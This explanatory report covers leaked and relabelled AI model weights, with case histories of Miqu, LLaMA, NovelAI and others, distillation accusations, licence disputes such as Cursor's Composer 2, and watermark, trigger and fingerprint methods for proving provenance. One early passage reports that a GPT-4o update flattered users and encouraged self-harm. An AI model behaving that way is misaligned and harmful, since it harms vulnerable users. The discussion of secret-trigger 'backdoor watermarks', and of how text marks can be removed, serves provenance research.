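# Leaked and relabelled AI model weights, and what proof of ownership can do about them

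## What counts as a leak or an unauthorised copy of a model?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its quality depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers, including Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, such as DeepSeek, publish them for anyone to download. But weights meant for a few people have turned up on public websites, and firms have built products on openly published models without naming the source. Developers and academic researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove where a model came from. Some hide a signal in the model before anyone else receives it, and others search for traces that ordinary training leaves in the weights.

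### What a model's files hold

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model converts every token so far into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and arrives at one more list, h, which represents the context. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the last step in its standard form:

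p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

W is a large table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, b is a list of corrections, and softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Separate software then uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts the next round. The numbers in W and b are weights, as are those inside the layers and those that convert tokens into lists at the start. Models with 70 billion weights are no longer unusual, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

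A published model is normally a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space, and developers split them across several large files. The folder also contains a short configuration file that gives the number and size of the layers, a file that defines how text is split into tokens, and usually a licence and a description. The software that runs the model is separate, and free programs can run models from most developers. The model can run without contacting the developer, so anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can use it, change it and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

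Customers of a closed model, by contrast, send text to the developer's servers, often through an API (an interface that lets other programs submit requests), and get text back. The developer can screen requests, close accounts or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

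Models of the second sort are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download under licence terms that range from very free to restrictive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can query to models whose weights, code and training data are all available without restriction. Most developers of downloadable models publish neither the training data nor the training code, although many people call all such models "open source". Some developers also attach conditions that open-source software would not carry, as Meta does with its Llama models. A person can therefore hold the files lawfully and still break the licence by what they do with them.

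### How copies change

A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights. Most of the copies that cause disputes are derivatives, and three ways of making them are very common.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it a little further on chosen examples, such as legal documents or customer conversations. Many people do it with an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the user adds to the original weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.

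Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, but only about 35 GB at 4 bits (a little more in practice, because the file also has to store the scale of the rounding). The larger version needs several data-centre processors, while the smaller one can run on a well-equipped desktop, so a quantised copy is much easier to spread. Quantisation also changes nearly every number in the files, so a byte-by-byte comparison with the original will find no match, although the model behaves almost as before.

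*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face has over 1.5 million models, with more than 100,000 added each month, and that merged language models there often become more popular than the models they came from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued general training for 16% and quantised models for 4%. About 7% of downloads are of models at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

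*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models and finds that licences tend to change from restrictive, commercial terms to looser ones as models are derived from one another. Some licences let the maker of a derivative choose new terms, so this pattern does not prove mass infringement. However, the licence listed on a derivative is a poor guide to what the original developer allowed.

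### Four situations

People use "leaked" and "stolen" for events that have little in common, and the differences decide what proof of ownership could achieve.

A leak is the publication of weights that the developer had kept private or given only to selected people, so the public never had permission to hold them. The best-known cases are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and the Mistral AI model known as Miqu in January 2024. According to Xu and colleagues, weights can get out through mishandling by people with access or through attacks from outside. Only outside attacks are theft in the ordinary sense, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The known leaks are consistent with this, because someone with legitimate access can upload the files without a break-in.

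Sometimes a developer also releases a model deliberately, then changes its mind and takes the page down, but copies remain on other people's accounts and on private disks. According to the same report, removal is a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions, though determined ones can still find a copy. Whether the remaining copies are unauthorised depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, a common one for open-weight models, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so people who downloaded the model under it may go on using and sharing it after the developer withdraws it. Proof of ownership helps little in these cases, because who made the model is seldom in doubt.

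Proof of ownership is far more useful when someone reuses an openly licensed model against its terms or under another name. The files were public and anyone could lawfully hold them. The complaint is that the user ignored a condition, such as a ban on commercial use or a duty to credit the developer. Xu and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which someone makes minimal changes to a released model and then redistributes it, sometimes for money. Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi, raised questions about this kind of reuse in 2026. The origin of the weights may also be in dispute, since a firm that has relabelled a model has a reason to deny where it came from. Passing on leaked weights and passing on a model in breach of its licence are both unauthorised redistribution.

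Finally, a developer can imitate a model without having its files. In distillation, the imitator sends the original many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model has its own weights and may have a different internal design.

The US government's 2026 accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, and they followed complaints from two American developers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, alleged in a memorandum that entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to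 PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He also said the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Three US security agencies made the most detailed accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these firms extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, partly through resellers that got round geographic restrictions and made the requests hard to trace. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, but object to the scale and to the breach of the American companies'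 terms of use. The models they say Moonshot AI distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had itself published. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral method that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Even if the agencies are right in every detail, the campaigns they describe are distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and not weight leaks. The language of the debate makes this easy to miss. In April, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill targets model extraction attacks, with a public list of those responsible and sanctions against them. To prove distillation,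 a developer has to show that another model learned from the answers of the developer's model, not that it contains the same weights, so a direct comparison of the two sets of weights will not prove it.

### Marks, fingerprints and tests

Evidence that one model derives from another comes in two broad forms, embedded marks and intrinsic fingerprints. An embedded mark is a signal that the developer deliberately puts into a model to identify copies later. It is often a trigger, a secret prompt to which the marked model gives a registered answer that other models almost never give. An intrinsic fingerprint is a recognisable trace that ordinary training leaves. It may lie in the statistics of the weights, in how the layers respond to chosen inputs, or in patterns in the model's answers.

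Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, put the logic of the two into symbols. A developer with a secret key k applies an embedding procedure E to its model M and releases the result, E_k(M). Someone obtains a copy and changes it, by fine-tuning for instance. Call that change τ. The suspect model is then

M′ = τ(E_k(M))

and the developer runs a detector that uses the same key k to look for the mark in M′. For an intrinsic fingerprint there is no key. The detector takes evidence from the original and from the suspect, and measures how similar they are. The practical difference is partly one of timing. A developer has to embed a mark before the copy escapes, whereas anyone with suitable access can look for a fingerprint afterwards, even in models whose makers never thought about the problem. On the other hand a fingerprint yields a degree of resemblance,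 and somebody has to decide how much resemblance is too much. Both kinds of test can miss a real copy, and both can raise a false alarm. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly identifies as copies.

Tests also differ in the access they require. White-box tests require the suspect model's weights, while black-box tests require only its answers or the probabilities it assigns to them. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box category for tests that use limited internal information. If a leaked model is available for download, its developer can use any of these. If a company offers a suspected copy only as an online service, the developer can use only black-box tests unless the company cooperates or a court intervenes.

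It is hard to tell how many developers embed marks in their models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten leading open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no mention of provenance techniques. They caution that developers may use such techniques without documenting them, and a developer relying on a secret trigger would have some reason not to disclose it.

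The terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" have no settled meanings in the research papers. Liu and colleagues use "watermark" for signals that someone embeds in a model and "fingerprint" for traces the model already had. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both, and divide it into invasive and intrinsic kinds. They note that the word once covered only methods that leave the model unchanged. The same technique, a secret trigger with a fixed response, is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. A claim that "fingerprints" survive fine-tuning could therefore refer to either kind of evidence, and the only way to tell is to check whether the method changes the model.

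Another use of "watermark" causes more serious confusion. Much of the work on watermarking language models is about marking the text they write, so that a teacher or a newspaper can tell that a passage came from a machine. A common method nudges the choice of each token towards a secret subset of the vocabulary, and a detector counts how often those tokens occur. The nudge usually happens in the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, outside the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can remove the mark by running them with different software. Casper and colleagues conclude that a mark which is harder to tamper with has to be "baked into" the weights. Some researchers have done that with text marks by training the model itself to favour the marked tokens. Xu and colleagues still class those methods as text watermarking, because their purpose is to identify text a model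 has written, not to show who owns the model.

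## Which restricted models have leaked, and how did their developers respond?

### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded files to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The "70b" in the name meant that the model had 70 billion weights, but the uploader did not say who had trained it.

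The files held quantised weights. The version that other users later converted had about 5 bits per weight and took up roughly 44 GB. That was small enough for hobbyists to run, and they soon began testing it and arguing about where it came from.

One clue to Miqu's origin was that its page on Hugging Face gave the same prompt layout as Mistral's models. Developers train a chat model on conversations with markers around each user instruction, and the model answers best when prompts follow the same layout. This was weak evidence, because anyone can train a model on any layout, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models used very similar markers. The test scores were stronger evidence, because few developers could have trained a model that performed so well. On EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue, Miqu came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model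 on most tests. In users' first trials, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which customers could use only through an API. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

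These clues could not prove that the model was Mistral's, since a rival might have trained a model to behave like one of Mistral's, and an uploader can choose any name. Some users suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose, because the company often released models without an announcement and had first published Mixtral as a bare download link. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, according to the date on Slashdot's copy of the VentureBeat report. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which he said Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, as soon as it could use its whole computing cluster, so that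 it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. The main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked weights were about four months old.

Mistral has not said publicly what the watermark was or which customer the employee worked for. In a discussion on the model's page, one user wondered whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the model, and another replied that Mistral had given its partners a quantised version. No reply from Mistral appears there. Mensch's one-word description could refer to a trigger, a statistical pattern in the weights, or something in the files unrelated to the weights. If every customer's copy had the same mark, Mistral could have used it to show that the leaked model was its own, but not whose copy it was. Identifying the copy would have required a recipient mark,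 which differs for each customer.

Mensch also did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the employee. Only a few customers had the model, and access records or a confession might have been enough to identify the leaker. The public record does not support citing Miqu as a success for watermarking, as people sometimes do. It contains Mensch's statement that a mark existed, but no description of the mark, no test result and no account of how Mistral used it.

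Mistral had started from Meta's Llama 2 weights, which would have complicated a purely technical proof of ownership. An intrinsic fingerprint might have tied Miqu to Meta as well as to Mistral. Someone would then have had to separate the traces of Mistral's training from those of Meta's, or compare Miqu with Mistral's unpublished copy.

Mensch's reaction surprised many people. He appears to have opened a pull request on the leaker's Hugging Face page (a proposal to change a project's files, which the owner can accept or refuse), titled *Might consider attribution*, with no description. The Decoder took it as a joke and reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the model. The page was still up when VentureBeat wrote about it. Hugging Face publishes a register of the takedown notices it receives, and the 15 entries from June 2022 to July 2024 include Meta, Stability AI and the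 New York Times but not Mistral. Mistral could have made a private request that left no entry there, but nothing suggests that it did.

Users disagreed about whether the model should stay on Hugging Face. One filed a report, *Ethical issue(s)*, asking for its removal out of respect for Mistral's earlier open releases. He feared a precedent that would make companies less willing to publish there. Others answered that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. In the discussion under Mensch's pull request, some users urged him to publish the full-precision weights now that the model was out. A commenter who found this outrageous pointed out that Miqu was an early-access model that might have faults Mistral had not yet found, and that Mistral had chosen not to demand a takedown, though it could have. The users promising to re-upload the files were probably right that a takedown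 could not have recovered them. It would only have made the model harder for casual users to get, and Mistral may have seen little benefit in that for an old model, particularly as the leak was good publicity. Mensch ended his statement by saying that the company had made good progress since and telling readers to "stay tuned".

By the time he wrote, derivatives were already circulating. A user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit files back to 16 bits. Quantisation had rounded each weight to one of 32 values, scaled to fit its small group of weights, and the conversion stored these rounded values in a larger format. This roughly tripled the file size without making the model more accurate. But standard training software expects the larger format, so the conversion made Miqu much easier to fine-tune. *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, dates this version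 to 30 January. A fine-tune followed a day later, on the date of Mensch's statement. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) describes it as a quick experiment by two developers, Undi and IkariDev, to see how well Miqu responded to further training.

The page for *Senku 70B Full 4.0bpw h6 exl2*, another fine-tune of Miqu, reports an EQ-Bench score of 84.89 and describes Miqu as "allegedly an early mistral medium", a label Mensch had not used. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a merge of Miqu with itself. Its maker interleaved repeated blocks of layers from the 16-bit conversion to make a model with 120 layers and about 103 billion weights.

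The makers of these versions attached their own licence terms. 152334H added a licence called NOMERGE, but the maker of the 103-billion-weight version merged the model anyway. MiquMaid's makers chose a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Senku's maker released his own changes without conditions and noted that the rest was the leaked model. The merge in Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix* is for personal use only, and the stated reason is that it derives from a leaked Mistral model. None of these people could license Mistral's weights, and some of them plainly knew it, but they did not hide the source. The page for the 103-billion-weight version, still online in August 2026, credits Mistral with the original, unreleased model. Featherless, which runs models for its customers, still listed the 16-bit conversion in June 2026.

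### LLaMA

Mistral had built Miqu from Llama 2, whose predecessor, LLaMA, had itself leaked. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta offered the files to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence. The files were worth having because LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on each of 20 tests, although GPT-3 was almost three times the size of the largest LLaMA model.

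About a week later a 4chan user posted a torrent of the whole set. People who download a torrent pass pieces of it on to others, so the developer has no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent links to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the proposal as a joke about the application process.

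The shared files contained a clue to the leaker's identity. A developer known as shawwn explained it to The Verge on 6 March 2023 and published the transcript. He had started the torrent, found it slow, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working link that downloaded the files from Meta's servers at 220 MB per second. He concluded that Meta had sent the link to the leaker, and that the leaker had included it by accident. He told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

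He thought Meta could probably trace the leaker by finding the matching link in its records, because it had approved applicants one at a time and, he supposed, generated a separate link for each. He was guessing about Meta's system from outside, although Analytics India Magazine also reported that the files contained the leaker's identifier. A match would have identified only the approved account, and a colleague or an intruder might have used that account's link. The link was also in a separate file from the weights, so a more careful leaker could have deleted it and the copies would have worked just as well. It is not publicly known whether Meta investigated the link or what it found.

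Disabling the link did not stop the downloads for long, because shawwn already had the files. The four models together have about 118 billion weights, which take up about 236 GB at 16 bits each. Giving away that much data is normally expensive because storage companies charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, but he used a new Cloudflare service that had no such charge. Within 90 minutes he had put up a complete copy, and he changed his download script, llama-dl, to point to it. He assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA this way.

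Many of them were disappointed at first. shawwn blamed Meta's accompanying software, which used poor settings for choosing tokens and did nothing to discourage the model from repeating itself. After changing the settings, he found the output close to that of OpenAI's best GPT-3 model.

Meta tried to get copies removed. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives copyright holders a standard procedure for asking websites to take material down, though it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. Hugging Face's register lists a notice from Meta on 6 March 2023. The site's staff posted warnings on the affected pages (for example, osanseviero in *Legal issue(s)*) and asked both the uploaders and Meta to discuss the claim in public. In another thread, also titled *Legal issue(s)*, the uploader replied that his repository (a project's folder of files) was "merely a dataset dump" and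 gave the addresses of two more copies. A commenter later found that the link to one of them, the repository where Hugging Face had opened its main discussion of the case, no longer worked.

GitHub acted on a larger scale. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent it a notice through the company OpSec Online, naming only one repository, shawwn's llama-dl. Other users had made hundreds of forks, which are copies of a repository under their own accounts. Meta's agent had looked at some of them and alleged that all or most infringed in the same way. Under GitHub's rules for networks of more than 100 repositories, that allegation was enough for GitHub to apply the notice to all 403 repositories. Llama-dl contained a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so Meta complained of "facilitating the downloading" as well as of hosting.

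Meta linked to its announcement of LLaMA, stated a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised, and declared under penalty of perjury that its agent could act for the owner. It supplied no technical evidence that the files were LLaMA. A fingerprint or a trigger would have added nothing, because nobody had claimed that the weights were anything else.

The notices removed particular pages, but the model remained available. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted a copy of the smallest version, *llama 7b*. Its page says that people should use it only if Meta has already granted them access and they have lost their files or had trouble converting them.

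In Washington, Meta drew more criticism than the leaker. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that, with so few protections in place, Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment instead of the files. They also asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution and use since then, including any takedown notices.

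The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and can keep a few large firms from dominating the field, but they worried that Meta could no longer correct LLaMA when people abused it. As an example, they reported that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. This example shows less about the leak than they suggested. LLaMA was a research model that simply continued text, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. The leak changed who could use LLaMA, but its lack of refusals came from how Meta had built it, and the approved researchers had the same model.

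Six weeks after the letter, Meta gave up restricted access. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 18 July, allowed anyone who accepted its terms to use, copy, modify and distribute the new model, including for most commercial purposes. In the later argument over Miqu, one Hugging Face user claimed that Llama 2 would not have existed without the first leak. The timing is consistent with that claim, and Meta had certainly seen how much outside developers could do with its weights. But the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist already regarded open models as key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might have opened access anyway.

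### NovelAI, WizardLM-2 and Llama 3.1 405B

The earliest of these leaks involved the image model behind NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and illustrations. Its developer, Anlatan, had kept the model private, but after a data breach on 6 October 2022, the service's source code and model files were soon circulating online.

Anlatan pursued the copies for weeks. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the Japanese means "suspected copyright infringement"), quotes a complaint Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about online notebooks that people were using to distribute the leaked model. Hugging Face's register has a 22 November notice from NovelAI. On 30 November Anlatan (2022) wrote to GitHub about a user it had already caught once distributing its model and code. The user's repository had links to the leaked software and a copy of some of the code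 that ran Anlatan's service. Anlatan also listed 23 forks. GitHub first gave the owners of some or all of the repositories a chance to make changes and told them how to contest the claim.

As with Meta, the developer simply stated that the work was its own. It had evidence beyond the weights, because the copied code matched code in its private repository. The effort did not remove the model from the internet. In September 2025, Hugging Face still hosted a 4.27 GB file that its uploader had labelled "NovelAI Leak", in a repository called SurpassHR, in *ModelBackup*. The uploader had marked the repository with the GPL, a free software licence.

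The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed theft of model weights, but NovelAI's private model files spread after a breach, which looks very much like theft. The takedown notices do not explain how the files got out, and the discrepancy may depend on what the report counts as confirmed.

Microsoft researchers intentionally released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 but deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

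OctoAI, a company that ran models for other firms, also kept WizardLM-2 available. It had begun offering the model almost immediately after release, and Microsoft withdrew it soon afterwards. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the company kept it as an experimental model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and ran its own toxicity test. The new name was accurate, because Microsoft had made the model by fine-tuning one of Mistral's, but a customer who saw only the name would not have learned that Microsoft was involved. OctoAI disclosed this on its blog, so it was not passing the model off as its own.

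Meta's second leak, in July 2024, mattered much less because the company already planned to publish the weights. The files for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model so far, appeared on 4chan a day or so before the release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that someone had accidentally exposed them in a Hugging Face repository, and put their size at almost 820 GB. This fits the full model, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each come to 810 GB. Few private individuals had the hardware to run it. Meta released the model with open weights on 23 July, which Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* also gives as the release date.

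### Events of 2026 in which no weights are known to have escaped

Some reported leaks involved access to a model or its developer's source code rather than weights. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its ability to find security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from details in an earlier breach at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Nobody has reported that the group took the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. A month later a hacking group called TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for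 sale at up to $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody paid, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device affected by malicious code in third-party software, and found no impact on its wider infrastructure. The hackers described the 5 GB they took as source code, and 5 GB is far too small for the weights of a large model, even a heavily quantised one. When a seller advertised Mistral source code on 17 September, the company denied any intrusion, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that the code on offer looked much like what the hackers had taken in May.

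### Why the responses differed

The developers' responses follow their commercial positions fairly closely. Anlatan earned its money from a private model, and anyone with the leaked files no longer needed a subscription, so it sent notices to at least three companies. Mistral had better models on the way and lost little by leaving an old one online. Meta fought the spread of LLaMA while it still restricted access, but had no reason to fight the leak of Llama 3.1 405B, which it was about to give away. These are inferences from what the companies did, because none has explained its choice in detail.

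Nobody in these cases claimed someone else's model as their own. The uploaders of LLaMA and NovelAI advertised the source because it made the files worth downloading. Miqu's uploader did not name the source, but no rival claimed the model, and everyone accepted Mensch's word. Technical evidence could have helped only to identify who had passed the files on.

The list is biased toward public leaks, which are known because someone published the files and others talked about them. A firm that secretly ran leaked weights behind its own API would leave no torrent or repository.

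| Case | Route out | Developer's response | Did copies stay available? | Did anyone dispute ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Data breach; details not public | Takedown notices to Google, Hugging Face and GitHub | Yes; one was on Hugging Face in September 2025 | No |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Someone shared the files by torrent, with a download link from Meta among them | Disabled the link; takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub; open release of the successor | Yes; one was on Hugging Face in August 2026 | No |
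| Miqu, January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Confirmed the leak and asked for credit; no known takedown request | Yes, with many derivatives; a host listed one in June 2026 | No, though the maker was unknown for about three days |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft published it, then withdrew it within hours | Deleted its own pages; declined to comment | Yes; users re-uploaded it and a hosting company offered it | No |
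| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Reportedly an accidental exposure on Hugging Face, then 4chan | Released the weights openly | Yes, from Meta itself | No |

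## How have openly released models been presented as someone else's?

Developers who publish a model's weights keep some control over them through the licence.

### What the licences ask for

The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with a work as long as every copy, or substantial part of one, includes the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Some other licences forbid commercial use, "share-alike" terms require derivatives to carry the same licence, and several AI-specific licences ban particular uses, such as surveillance. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who distributes Meta's Llama 4 or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" prominently and keep an attribution notice in a file called NOTICE. If they used Llama to make a new model, its name must begin with "Llama".

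Moonshot AI added one condition to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, lists the K2 text as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must display "Kimi K2" prominently on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Kimi K2.5 licence, which two forum users, Tepix and dheera, quoted when the model came out in January 2026, has the same thresholds but requires the name "Kimi K2.5". A product that exceeds neither threshold only has to meet the ordinary MIT conditions.

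Moonshot's addition covers a case that the MIT condition may not. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells the answers gives nobody a copy of the files, so arguably it doesn't have to include the notice anywhere. The display clause depends on use instead. It is also vague, as Moming Duan (2025) pointed out in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a licensing mailing list shortly after K2 appeared. Duan asked whether the clause would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean the training data for another model, what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence also allows sublicensing.

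People usually breach terms like these by leaving something out, such as a licence file or a line of credit. An outsider can notice the omission only if they already know where the model came from.

### Composer 2

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level", gave prices and test scores, and attributed the improvement to its first run of continued pretraining, which means further general training of an existing model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) noted that the post did not name the existing model.

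According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found the model's name within hours. Fynn used a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the servers it contacts, to read the requests Cursor's software sent. One contained the model's full identifier, accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" plainly means Kimi K2.5. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. "0317" looks like a date two days before Composer 2's launch. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

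The identifier was good evidence, even though it was only a label, because Cursor's engineers had chosen it for their own use and had no reason to call an unrelated model Kimi. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was another clue. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fynn recognised Kimi's tokenizer within 24 hours, although VentureBeat's account mentions only the identifier. People can compare tokenizers without seeing the files, for example by sending the same unusual passages to two services and comparing the token counts. A match does not prove that one model derives from the other, since Moonshot publishes its tokenizer and anyone can train a new model with it. A mismatch would have been more informative, because developers who build on an existing model nearly always keep its tokenizer.

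Cursor did not dispute the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours and said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 openly. Cursor had chosen it for its efficiency and its results on internal tests of, among other things, coding knowledge and how well a model predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor trained the model further on data that was mostly code, then with reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Composer 2 was therefore a heavily altered derivative, but Moonshot's licence covers derivatives regardless of how much further training they receive.

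According to the blog WhyOps, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly asked a Cursor co-founder why Cursor was not respecting the licence. Two colleagues supported him but later deleted their posts. Then, on 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

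Cursor seems to have been in breach if only the public licence applied. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, and WhyOps found no Kimi label in the product. But a copyright holder can give a particular customer different terms, and Moonshot's statement suggests that Cursor had some, directly or through Fireworks. Those terms are not public. They may have waived the display clause, or Moonshot may have decided not to enforce it against a valuable partner. Either way, it was discourteous of Cursor to present the model as its own work without crediting a company that had done a substantial part of it, as Sanger more or less admitted.

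VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may have kept silent because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and because some American customers are wary of Chinese models. Cursor has not confirmed either motive. Digital Applied reports that in May, Cursor launched Composer 2.5, also a derivative of Kimi K2.5, and named the base model from the start. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, told two U.S. House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

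Moonshot has tightened its terms. The licence for its July 2026 model, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires companies that sell access to models and have total revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Moonshot has not said that the Composer 2 affair prompted the change.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Two days before Cursor's launch, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released a model with a similar gap in its description. Rakuten (2026) called the model, Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The company developed it in a programme backed by the Japanese government and published it under Apache 2.0. In the model's description, a copy of which survives on Hugging Face, Rakuten credited only "the best from the open-source community" and its own data, engineering and research.

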